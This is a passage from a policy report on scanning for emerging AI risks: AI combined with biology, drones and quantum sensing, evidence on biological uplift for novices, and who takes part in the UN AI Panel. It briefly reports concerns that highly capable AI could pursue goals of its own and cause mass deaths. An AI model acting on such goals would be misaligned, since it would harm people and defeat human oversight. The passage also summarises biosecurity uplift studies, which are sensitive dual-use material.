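To cover open-weight models, a team also has to look beyond a few American companies. The UN AI Panel names developers in China, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. It also reports that developers in poorer countries have adapted these models to predict crop yields and read medical images. With open-weight models, sensitive data can stay in the country, and no foreign company can revoke access. The team should record these benefits alongside the dangers. If it records every open release simply as a threat, it will misinform governments and lose the support of countries that rely on such models.

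### A grid for setting the scope

The team can set its scope with a grid. The rows are technologies that AI might combine with, and the columns are four things AI might add: design, discovery, automation and coordination. Design means proposing something new, such as a protein or an aircraft part. Discovery means finding something that already exists, such as a software flaw or a faint signal in noisy data. Automation means doing work that people used to do, and coordination means managing many machines or steps towards one goal.

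In each cell, the team notes who controls the bottleneck, which treaty applies and what the team could observe before harm occurs. A bottleneck is a step that would be hard for a dangerous project to avoid and that someone could refuse to provide. Below is the biology row, with one cell per line.

| What AI adds to biology | Who holds the bottleneck | Which treaty applies | What a team could observe |
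|---|---|---|---|
| Design: proposing new proteins or genetic sequences | Companies that make DNA to order; laboratories that can test designs | Biological Weapons Convention, which has no rule on checking DNA orders | New design tools and their safeguards; the share of DNA companies that check orders |
| Discovery: finding patterns in biological data | Holders of sensitive data; developers who choose what to train on | The same convention, which has no rule on training data | Publication of sensitive datasets; developers who stop excluding such data |
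| Automation: running experiments with little human work | Operators of remote laboratories | The same convention, which has no rule on checking laboratory customers | The number and location of such laboratories; their customer checks; orders they refuse |
| Coordination: linking software and laboratory equipment for one user | Developers of closed general-purpose models; nobody, if the model is open-weight | The same convention, which has no rule on AI agents | Results of harmless tests that cover a whole workflow; new links between chatbots and biology tools |

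The convention appears in every line because it bans biological weapons however people make them, so the useful entry in that column is the one that identifies a missing rule. The entry in the last line is "nobody", and if no one can refuse the AI step, the team has to look for a bottleneck later in the project, usually where someone needs physical material.

A grid with five technologies has 20 cells and 60 entries, too many for a small team to keep current. The team should first drop any cell where nobody can name anything to observe. The danger in that cell may still be real, but it is better suited to a scenario exercise. Of the remaining cells, the team should favor those where someone could act on a warning.

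The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) helps with the last column. The Federation, an American think tank that scientists from the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, uses a formula common in national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm and their abilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the damage that would follow. The polio virus still exists, for example, but the risk has fallen because vaccination has made far fewer people vulnerable to it. Under the formula, halving any of the three halves the risk. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally because the three affect one another. If defenders close one weakness, attackers may look for another.

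In the automation cell, a new model that can plan experiments is a sign of threat, a laboratory that doesn't check its customers is a vulnerability, and the consequences would be worse in a region where no hospital can identify an unusual disease. People who follow AI tend to look for new abilities, which are all signs of threat. A country with no AI companies can still find weak customer checks and badly equipped hospitals on its own territory, probably better than anyone abroad could.

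*Converging Risks* is based on workshops with more than 300 participants. Six roundtables covered nuclear stability, biosecurity, cyber operations, military decisions, highly autonomous AI and the links between them. The organisers did not seek consensus, and the themes they report are informed opinions rather than measurements. Nearly all the contributors they name work at American institutions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work. The themes are good evidence of what security specialists in the United States worry about, but they are not enough to decide which rows the world's grid should have. Each region should be able to propose rows before the team fills in any cells.

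### The evidence on biology

The spread of biological AI tools is fairly well documented. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of 57 leading tools that analysts examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, evidently drawing on the same study, adds that 23% of the leading tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. That works out to 13 tools, eight of them fully open source. Reclassifying one tool would shift the second percentage by several points, so governments shouldn't build policy on the exact number, but a scanning team can easily follow 13 tools by name. Another study cited in the report found safeguards of any kind in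 only 3% of 375 biological tools.

General-purpose models have also become good at answering questions about laboratory work. According to the Safety Report, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

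*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, which is different from answering questions about it. All participants were set a series of virology laboratory tasks; 77 had access to AI models and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better at one basic skill, growing cells. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of the internet group.

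This trial is some of the best evidence available, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence, and the statistical range for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The trial shows that the work is hard for beginners with or without AI, but it can't rule out that AI more than doubles their small chance of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a different part of the problem, with 57 novices who worked only on written and computer tasks.

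Experts interpret this evidence differently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a family of advanced biological models, describes a split between researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk and others who think AI will very likely help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also discusses a claim that the European Union's AI rules fail to cover dangerous biological models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who agreed that AI is lowering the expertise that misuse requires. Their agreement is some evidence of this effect, but not of its size. The UN AI Panel likewise calls the extent of the risk "poorly understood".

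Some of this uncertainty will last because studying weapons directly may break the law or lead researchers to publish something dangerous, so they use harmless tasks as substitutes. The Safety Report also notes that most tests examine one tool at a time, a gap that matters more for a scan of combinations. AI agents can now operate biological software and laboratory equipment for a user, but there is little research on how much easier this makes the work for someone without training. In the grid, the evidence is strongest for design and weakest for coordination, so the team should commission tests for the coordination cell before another count of tools.

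### The evidence on drones and printed weapons

Public evidence on drones is thinner. The UN AI Panel may not study autonomous weapons, and armies do not publish much of what they know. *Entangled Frontiers* (Wenting He, 2026), a primer for UNIDIR on AI and quantum technology, describes early experiments on planning flight paths and coordinating swarms. Swarms are hard to coordinate because the number of possible plans grows so fast. If each drone can make one of four moves, 10 drones have about a million joint moves, and 20 have about a trillion. Real software takes shortcuts instead of checking them all, but the problem still gets harder as a swarm grows. One study found that quantum computing might help in the longer term. For now, a scanning team would learn more by finding out how large a swarm anyone has flown with ordinary computers, and who flew it.

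There is hardly any evidence that AI makes a difference to printed weapons. Printing a weapon from a working file requires no AI. AI could in principle help people adapt a design to the parts they can get, but the Federation of American Scientists devoted none of its six roundtables to the subject, and it doesn't appear among the evidence gaps that the UN AI Panel lists. That may mean the risk is small, or that nobody has looked. Police and customs officers who seize drones and printed parts could help find out which, and many of them work in countries with no AI industry. An easy first step would be to ask a few such services whether they have found signs of AI use in the designs they seize. If they find none after a year or two, the team can drop the cell.

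### The evidence on quantum technology

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles to compute, measure or communicate. Wenting He calls its military uses in combination with AI largely speculative, with navigation as the one clear exception. Quantum sensors on a vehicle can measure tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field. AI filters out the noise, which makes up most of the readings, and matches the rest against a detailed magnetic map to locate the vehicle. These systems need no satellite signal, and companies have begun to sell them.

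This matters because jamming satellite signals is a common defence against drones and guided weapons. That defence will weaken if the sensors become small and cheap enough to use on drones. In the grid, this belongs under discovery. Sensor makers and the owners of detailed magnetic maps each control a bottleneck. A team could track the size and price of the sensors and the publication of new maps without access to military secrets. The same sensors could also help to find stealthy vehicles, so advances that improve one side's navigation may also help the other side detect its vehicles.

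Quantum computing is much further from changing AI. According to Wenting He, nobody has shown a quantum machine-learning model beating the best ordinary AI on a real-world task. The most advanced superconducting processors make errors in roughly 0.1% to 1% of their two-qubit operations, while useful work in chemistry will probably require an error rate of about 0.0001%, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower. A team can check the error rate once a year and spend little time on quantum computing until the rate drops sharply. AI may speed up that drop, since researchers already use it to predict and correct errors in quantum machines.

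Diplomats have only begun to discuss these questions. UNIDIR describes quantum technology as a fairly new topic in talks on nuclear disarmament, and experts at its meeting advised against considering it separately from AI. The UN AI Panel lists quantum applications as a possible subject for a future brief.

### Is "convergence" too vague to guide a scan?

AI touches almost everything, so a team told to look for "convergence" could justify watching anything. The literature also uses the word in different ways. In *Converging Risks*, it refers broadly to AI's entry into many areas of global security. Wenting He uses it both when one technology speeds up progress in another, as when AI corrects errors in a quantum computer, and when two technologies together do something new, as when AI turns a quantum sensor's readings into a position.

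The team uses a simple test to keep to the narrower meaning of convergence. It asks whether the danger would be much the same without the AI, and then whether it would be much the same without the other technology. If the answer to either question is yes, the case is not convergence. Magnetic navigation counts as convergence because the sensor's readings are mostly noise without the AI, and the AI has nothing to work on without the sensor. A 3D-printed pistol does not count, because the file prints just as well without AI. It may still be a serious problem, but one for a body that deals with firearms.

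A scanning team can also sort cases by maturity and give each group its own schedule, which a single heading like "AI and quantum" wouldn't allow. Wenting He divides combinations of AI and quantum technology by whether the data and the algorithms are ordinary or quantum. Today's AI uses ordinary algorithms to process ordinary data. Ordinary algorithms can also process quantum data, as in magnetic navigation, and quantum algorithms can process ordinary data, as in experimental machine learning. Most uses of these two mixed types are near- to medium-term prospects. A fully quantum system would need hardware that doesn't yet exist.

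The test misses some dangers. *Converging Risks* argues that the most important change is a shift towards failures caused by interactions among systems that may each work well alone. For instance, automated trading programs can set one another off and cause sudden swings in a market. Removing one ingredient at a time would not reveal that danger. The team should therefore keep a list of signals that fit no cell and review it at every update. If several similar signals accumulate, the team should add a row.

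### The fear of technology denial

Poorer states have a different worry about the grid. If an international body lists dangerous combinations of technologies, exporting countries may use the list as a reason not to sell those technologies. For example, a health ministry that orders DNA synthesis equipment to develop vaccines might have its order treated as a security concern.

The Biological Weapons Convention contains both sides of this argument. Article III forbids states from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Disagreement over how to reconcile the two has held up the convention's science body, and proposals for AI could restart it. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, recommends delaying broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers and giving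 trusted defenders access first. It also asks who would qualify as a trusted defender, when restrictions should expire and how to avoid favouritism. A public health laboratory in Dhaka or Kinshasa is plainly a defender, but it could be left out if it has nobody in Washington or Beijing to vouch for it.

Denying a country technology can also make everyone less safe. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI systems that carry out research, warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct international cooperation, preparation for epidemics and independent safety research. In the Federation's formula, refusing to sell to a country may lower the threat a little but raise vulnerability and consequence, because that country will be slower to detect an outbreak and treat the sick.

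The scanning body can reduce the problem by listing practices instead of technologies. For example, it can list "DNA companies that do not check their orders", a practice that a company in any country can correct, instead of "DNA synthesis", which puts every buyer and seller under suspicion. The team can also add a fourth entry to each cell, on who uses the technology for good purposes and what they would lose if the bottleneck closed. It can also record refusals and sudden cut-offs as signals in their own right, since for many countries these are among the more likely dangers.

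These measures do not fully remove the difficulty, because a list of bottlenecks also shows where a refusal would hurt most, and the body cannot control how exporters use it. But exporting states already keep their own control lists and do not need the UN's permission to refuse a sale. A public list of practices would at least let an importer ask which of its practices fell short and then fix them, though the deadlock over the biological weapons treaty suggests that exporters will not readily accept a duty to answer that question.

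## Choosing who takes part and giving every region influence

Exporting and importing countries are unlikely to trust the same list of dangers unless people from both helped write it. But a scanning body has few seats. The UN AI Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, so 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on it. Most governments therefore need another way to influence the work, and the number of nationalities among the members does not show whether they have one.

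### Four levels of inclusion

Suppose a scanning panel appoints a fraud analyst from Malawi's telephone regulator. At the lowest level of inclusion, she only attends the meetings and is named in the report. She helps set the questions if the panel agrees, at her request, to look at voice-cloning tools that work in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. She shapes the judgement if the panel reads the complaints she has collected and rewrites a draft that called voice fraud a minor problem. Finally, her country receives results it can use if the regulator gets a short notice on what phone companies should look for, in time to act on it.

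A country can have one of these without the others. Malawi could get a useful notice without having a member on the panel, or have a member whose questions the panel never takes up. When the UN (2026) released the Panel's first report, Guterres called its science "drawn from every region, and available to every government". That describes who took part and who can get the results, but not who chose the questions or whose judgement prevailed.

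The choice of questions can change a whole process. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of writing on global AI governance, notes that when India hosted the AI safety summit, it emphasised impact and the distribution of benefits among nations. India could do that because the host sets much of the agenda, and sending a few more attendees would not have had the same effect.

Delivering the findings also takes more than publishing a report. The UN AI Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A ministry without that expertise can do little with a table of test scores. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observes that many leaders see inclusion as a crucial first step, and Okolo and Raji (2026) want resources to be redistributed alongside it.

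A scanning body can check all four levels if it keeps the right records. Seats are easy to count. For the other three levels, the secretariat should record who proposed each topic, which comments changed a draft, and what ministries did with the result within, say, six months. The body could then spot problems that its membership list doesn't show, such as African experts holding a fifth of the seats but proposing only one topic in 50.

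### Does wide participation improve the work?

Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign on AI policy, gives the two usual reasons for wide participation, which are that it improves detection and widens acceptance. It argues, for example, that people in the Global South know how to manage AI risks in informal economies, where much trade happens without contracts or records.

The evidence that a more diverse panel finds more real dangers is thin. It consists mostly of plausible examples, and neither Encode Justice nor the African researchers who make a similar case test the claim. Social media offers some indirect support, because a company moderating posts from far away both raised false alarms and missed real dangers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North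 Africa 77% of the time in 2020. Meta's moderation also missed hate speech and violent content during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. But moderating posts is a different job from scanning for new risks, and better software might have helped as much as more local staff.

In a contrasting case from the same paper, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments for its social media accounts before Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI found the operation and banned the accounts. The company could see how people were using its product, which a local observer could not. Local knowledge therefore complements access to company data but cannot replace it.

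A scanning body could test the detection claim fairly cheaply. It could recruit one team mainly from countries with frontier AI and another mainly from other countries, and ask each to list 50 signals without conferring with the other. Two years later, reviewers who don't know which team listed each signal would check which signals preceded documented harm. If the second team had found only duplicates and false alarms, including it would have to be justified by other reasons. The reviewers would need to search local records carefully, because harm in a country with few investigators may not be recorded in an international database, and they could then mistake a good signal for a false alarm.

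There is more evidence on legitimacy, but it is mixed. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. Speakers expected different things of the Panel. The European Union and its partners tied legitimacy to scientific excellence and independence, Iran said developing countries must be heard, and China wanted the Panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

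The United States did not support the Panel, even though two of its members are US nationals, and objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Ukraine backed the Panel but abstained because of one member, a Russian expert who works for a state-owned bank. A broad membership probably helped to win the 117 votes, but voting to appoint experts requires little of a government. Support will be harder to win when the Panel warns of a problem that is expensive to fix.

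*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. Such low participation is sometimes offered as further evidence, but it does not show that the other 34 would have signed if they had helped with the drafting.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* suggests that the strongest argument for including all countries may instead be that rules on AI have to be global to be effective, because bad actors can move or hide their location. Encode Justice similarly warns that companies could exploit countries with weaker rules. This argument holds even if a diverse panel detects no additional risks. For example, a warning about DNA companies that do not check their orders achieves little if the one country where such a company operates ignores it.

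### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN advertised the unpaid three-year posts from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* required applications in English, with a form and a CV of up to three pages. UN employees could not apply, and no more than two members could share a nationality or employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 succeeded.

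Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) then reviewed the candidates, as Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General*. Guterres recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and the inclusion of people from both developing and developed countries. Government nominations received "due consideration". The Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

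The FAQ does not explain how the reviewers weighed these criteria or give the number of applicants from each region. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether an uneven result reflects the applicants or the selection. The Inquirer reported that an American diplomat complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. The United States had larger objections, but it was partly right on this point, and the UN could address it by publishing a one-page breakdown.

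The table below counts the members on the UN's *Panel Members* page by nationality and compares them with the UN's *Regional groups of Member States*. The Western group includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States, which the UN treats as a member of the group in elections. The last column shows how many of the 40 seats each group would have if the UN divided them in proportion to the number of member states in each group.

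| Regional group | Member states | Share of UN membership | Panel members | Share of Panel | Proportional seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 8 | 20% | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 10 | 25% | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 7.5% | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 10% | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 15 | 37.5% | 6 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share of seats, and every other group has less than its share. Latin America and the Caribbean has the fewest seats relative to its size. But nobody promised proportional seats, and other measures give different results. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people but only three of the 40 members.

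The limit of two members per nationality does little to balance the regions. Under that rule, the Western group's 29 states could supply 58 members, enough to fill the Panel. A minimum for each region would work better. If every group had at least six seats, Eastern Europe would gain three and Latin America and the Caribbean two, so only five of the 40 seats would move between regions.

Some members also work outside their country of nationality. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) counted members by where they are based and found nine in the United States and four in Britain. Africa had three members by this count, compared with eight by nationality. Some members are listed under different countries by different organisations. For example, the UN lists Rita Orji of Dalhousie University under Nigeria, while IDRC, Canada's development research agency, counts Orji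 as a Canadian member.

Kherroubi Garcia argues that people keep their identities when they move, and that experience of several countries enriches the Panel. That is a fair answer if the Panel needs broad understanding, but it is less convincing for horizon scanning, where recent local contacts matter. A researcher who left Dakar ten years ago may understand Senegal's politics very well but not hear about a scam that started there last month.

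A member's place of work can also be misleading. One of the three members based in Africa leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Tegawendé Bissyandé counts towards Luxembourg, where he is a professor, but he also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. He told AI4D, a network for AI research in developing countries, that he was "anchored" in both places. A scanning body should therefore ask candidates where they have worked in the past two years and whom they could call for information there, rather than rely on their passport or address.

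The Panel's members are less varied in expertise than in nationality. Kherroubi Garcia found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, with one member each from fields such as law, medicine and psychology. Only one of the short member biographies on the UN's page mentions cybersecurity, and none mentions biological or chemical weapons. The Panel is allowed to consult outside experts and will have to do so on security risks.

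### What African researchers add to the global lists

Segun and colleagues wrote their paper because African views had little influence on the debate about AI safety. They took the three categories of risk used in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunction and harm to society at large) and asked what each would look like in Africa. Many of their findings concern who causes the harm and how well a country can cope with it.

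The paper treats governments as a possible source of danger. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use facial recognition cameras to watch opponents, and activists in Uganda have voiced similar fears about the police. The paper also covers risks from foreign suppliers, including the growing dependence on American cloud companies. It cites allegations that China spied on the African Union's headquarters through surveillance cameras, which China denies.

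Armed groups appear in more detail than is usual in global reports. Islamist groups in several African countries could use open AI tools to produce propaganda and hide their identities. Tech Against Terrorism has archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material by terrorists and violent extremists worldwide. Militants might also capture AI-enabled weapons by attacking military bases, as they have attacked bases in Nigeria and Mali. A scanning team that tracks only who develops and buys such weapons would miss the ones militants capture.

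The paper also links disinformation to disease. During Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false rumours led some people to refuse treatment or attack health workers. Convincing fake recordings of doctors or officials could make the next outbreak harder to contain. A team that classifies disinformation as an election risk and disease as a biological risk could easily overlook this combination.

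The evidence for these risks varies in quality. The Ebola outbreaks began before today's AI tools were widely available, so they show how much damage rumours can do but not what AI adds. Kenya counted about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but this figure does not show how many involved AI. Under the Federation of American Scientists' formula, the paper is better evidence of vulnerability and consequence than of threat.

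Global lists have also begun to change. The UN AI Panel covers mobile-money fraud, deepfakes and dependence on foreign computing power. One of its members, Bissyandé, co-wrote the African paper. However, the Panel's non-military mandate still excludes much of what the paper reports about armed conflict.

African governments have done little work on AI safety, at least in the records the paper uses. Of 41 African countries in one global index, 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Researchers collected those data between November 2021 and November 2023, so the number is probably higher now. Even so, a scanning body can't simply ask each government for its list of signals, because in many countries nobody has the job of compiling one.

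### Why look at highly capable AI?

Some researchers from the Global South worry more about future systems. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) defines "highly capable AI" as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. It describes six dangers: economic decline as rich countries automate work they now send abroad, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, the erosion of local cultures, and deaths on a huge scale if such systems pursue goals of their own.

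Abungu and colleagues argue in their section on war that armed groups in poor countries could acquire advanced AI weapons even though they lack the knowledge and computers to build them. Foreign powers already face accusations of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and fighters can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers. Prices are likely to fall as well. In horizon scanning, transfers of weapons therefore deserve as much attention as their invention.

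The argument about manipulation is weaker. The paper claims that people in developing countries will be easier to manipulate, citing surveys in which they trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and an adult literacy rate in sub-Saharan Africa of 66% in 2020, against 89% worldwide. But the supporting research is mostly about belief in false information, and nobody yet knows whether schooling protects people against persuasive AI that adapts to each person.

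According to the paper, national rules will offer limited protection, because people can get around a ban on a foreign AI service with software that hides their location, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. At the end of 2024, the paper knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. It therefore argues that these countries should influence the technology while companies are still developing it. It recommends that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI in particular, and form coalitions to press leading companies and Western states.

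A government with failing hospitals may reasonably ask why it should spend money on AI systems that do not yet exist. The paper answers that the important decisions will have been made elsewhere by the time those systems arrive, which it expected within five to ten years. The wait may be short at the pace of progress that the UN AI Panel reports. It is less certain how much influence a coalition would have, a question that *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) had already raised. A shared study group would at least cost each participating country little, and it could supply a global scanning body with questions.

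The two African accounts overlap, and Abungu contributed to both. But one starts from human rights and harms that people already face, while the other starts from systems that companies are still trying to build. A single expert asked to speak for Africa would have to choose one account or represent both poorly.

### The assumptions behind a scan

People who look for future dangers start from what they already believe about how the world works. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applies this point to colonialism. Decolonial theories describe how patterns of power from colonial times still shape politics, economies and what counts as knowledge. The paper proposes using these theories for foresight, since patterns that have lasted for centuries may well continue in AI.

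For example, scanners usually send their warnings to governments, on the assumption that governments protect people. The Ugandan and Zimbabwean activists would dispute that, and some governments might respond to a warning about new surveillance software by buying it. A team that had considered this in advance might publish some findings openly, or send them to courts and journalists as well as governments.

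Mohamed and colleagues recommend "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of a field learn from those at its edges. A scanning body could apply this by asking a group from outside the countries that build frontier AI to write the first list of dangers, then asking experts from those countries to comment on it. Usually the experts write the draft and the others comment, and comments rarely change a draft's structure. The body could alternate the order each year and see whether the lists differ.

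This criticism applies to experts from every region. Someone from a capital city may know little about rural life, and a government's nominee may not want to discuss that government's surveillance cameras. Historical patterns can also mislead, because a new technology may create dangers with no colonial precedent. The theory is therefore most useful for finding omissions, and a team still needs other evidence to judge how serious each one is.

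### Tools for widening participation

Organisers can choose among several tools, but most help with only one or two of the four levels. The table gives each tool's main drawback and a sign that the tool is failing.

| Tool | What it can achieve | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State nomination | Governments take more interest in the results | Loyalty may count for more than skill | Nominees repeat their governments' positions |
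| Open call | The body finds people whom governments overlook | Staff must review thousands of applications | Most candidates from a region work outside it |
| Regional quota | Every region has a guaranteed number of seats | The choice for some seats is smaller | Regions fill their seats but propose few topics |
| Paid participation | People without secure salaries can take part | Fees, and dependence on whoever pays them | Members from poorer institutions miss meetings or resign |
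| Translation | More people can comment on drafts and use results | Translators' fees and some delay | Comments arrive only from English speakers |
| Regional scanning centre | A region develops its own questions and judgements | Permanent staff and computing power | The centre copies the global list or closes when a grant ends |
| Fellowship | People gain skills and contacts | Salaries and travel, and a temporary loss to the home institution | Fellows lose touch with their home region |
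| Evidence unit | Researchers in the region help decide what the evidence means | Trained staff and access to journals | The unit only answers questions written elsewhere |

The UN combined an open call with state nomination. One risk of this, shown by Ukraine's abstention, is that a government that distrusts a nominee's sponsor may also distrust the nominee. An open call alone partly avoids this problem, but people with free time, good English and well-connected colleagues are more likely to apply. To reach others, a body could accept applications in all six official UN languages and ask regional universities and professional associations to share the call.

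Unpaid work is a larger barrier to taking part than it looks. In the three months before its first report, the UN AI Panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, or four to five a week. Members may not have attended all of them, but a professor at a rich university can fit such work into a salaried job more easily than someone at a small charity. Time zones add to the burden. In May, a 7 a.m. call in California starts at 11 p.m. in Tokyo and midnight in Sydney, so the body should rotate meeting times.

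The body can pay its members without spending very much. If 40 people each worked one day a week for 45 weeks at an illustrative $400 a day, paying them all would cost $720,000 a year. If half of them had employers who gave them time for the work, paying only the others would cost $360,000. A flat fee for everyone is simpler and avoids marking some members as needy. The body should pay it from a common fund so that no member depends on a particular donor.

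Regional centres could help many countries that have no member on a global panel. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system that works in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly forum for the African Union's 55 members with a mandate of at least ten years. The long mandate is sensible because projects often end when their grants do. Tombe and Kilungu likewise argue in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance is not enough and that Africa needs stronger regional and national responses.

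An African centre would find it difficult to test frontier models locally, because the continent hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. It could rent computing capacity or share it with a foreign institute, and in the meantime it could study incidents, which takes less equipment. The proposed early-warning system would monitor social media, messaging and radio for fake content, but a repressive government could use the same equipment to monitor its critics. The centre should therefore be independent of police and intelligence services and store as little personal data as possible.

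Fellowships can worsen the shortage they are meant to relieve if talented people settle abroad. But Bissyandé's two posts suggest that fellows can be useful without returning full-time. A programme could pay for part of a job in the fellow's home country after the fellowship and check two years later whether the fellow still works with colleagues there.

Evidence units search systematically for research on a question, judge its quality and summarise what it shows. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page reports that several of the Board's briefs drew on work by units in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda as part of a pilot. This gives researchers in those countries a part in shaping the Board's judgements. However, the Board's members set the priorities on the Secretary-General's advice, so the units may have little say over the questions. The Board gives no costs or results for the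 pilot.

The next step is to let each unit propose one topic a year and to publish how its work changed a brief. A body with little money would probably gain more from a few such units than from more panel seats, since one unit can gather evidence from a whole region and keeps its knowledge when a member's term ends. This is a judgement based on how units and panels work, and nobody has yet published a comparison that would confirm it.

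### Does representation cost speed or expertise?

The UN AI Panel produced its first report quickly, which is evidence against critics' worry that wide representation will slow the body down. However, its members could draw on the International AI Safety Report, and they called their own report preliminary. The report represents a "broad consensus" rather than a unanimous view, and the Panel does not expect any member to endorse every point in it.

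A panel of ten countries that must reach consensus, as in the Biological Weapons Convention talks, could be slower than a panel of 40 without that rule. A scanning body can therefore include many regions and still work quickly if a majority can publish a finding and members who disagree can add a short dissent.

The worry about expertise is partly justified, because few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them work in a handful of countries. But with 65 applicants for every seat, the UN had plenty of candidates. The right qualifications also depend on the task. Someone skilled at examining a model's internal workings may not know how a border official in Niger would recognise a suspicious drone.

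*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) offers a compromise for AI summits. Countries would qualify for "Track 1" by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their concentration of experts or their authority over the companies that build the most advanced systems. The summits would also seek perspectives from the Global South. This might speed up technical agreements, but it would be risky for horizon scanning. If the selected group chose the questions, everyone else could only comment on a list that already reflected the concerns of countries with strong AI industries.

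A better arrangement would divide the work by task. A small technical group could examine urgent test results and issue an alert within days, without waiting for the full panel. The full panel would decide in advance what the technical group should test for, and regional members would advise on what the alert means for their countries. For example, if a new model were unusually good at imitating voices, the first notice might describe the ability, and a second, a week later, might list the banks and phone services in each region that rely on a caller's voice to confirm identity.

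Wide participation can also draw a scanning body away from security risks. At the General Assembly, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and institutions, as a "core issue". A scanning body that accepted every request for such help would soon have little time for scanning. But it should not reject them all, because a country that cannot detect an attack or investigate a fraud is a weak point. The body could accept requests for help in noticing or stopping a danger on its list, such as training a laboratory to identify an unusual pathogen, and refer general requests for computers or schooling to development agencies.

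## Gathering signals from research, tests, incidents and local observers

A scanning body can receive signals of a risk at many stages, from early research to the first harm. A researcher may publish an attack method, a testing institute may find that a new model can carry it out, and months later a bank or a hospital may see the damage. Earlier signals leave more time to act but are weaker evidence of whether anyone will do harm.

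| Source | How early it warns | What it misses | Who can get at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Often a year or more before wide use | Secret work; whether a method works outside the laboratory | Anyone, apart from journals that charge |
| Capability tests | Weeks or months before misuse, sometimes before release | Abilities nobody tested; attackers' intentions | The testers, then everyone if they publish |
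| Company disclosures | Usually on release day | Whatever the company did not test or left out | Anyone |
| Incident databases | After harm or a near miss | Cases that nobody reported | Anyone |
| Threat reports | Shortly before or after attacks begin | Countries the agency does not watch | Allies see more than the public |
| Local observers | Within days of the first cases | The cause and the scale | Whoever has earned their trust |

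*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) lists patents, clinical trials and research funding among the signs that a technology is emerging. These signs suit technologies that take years to build, such as sensors and laboratory robots, but are a poor fit for frontier AI. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, and by then developers have released and replaced several generations of models.

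Company disclosures arrive faster, but the company chooses what goes in. OpenAI's safety overview for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model to be more cautious with users it had flagged as high-risk, and that the model did better than its predecessor on a new set of alignment tests. Outsiders cannot tell which tests the company considered and dropped. A company's admission that its product is dangerous deserves more weight because the company may have to restrict sales as a result, although some people suspect that such admissions are advertising.

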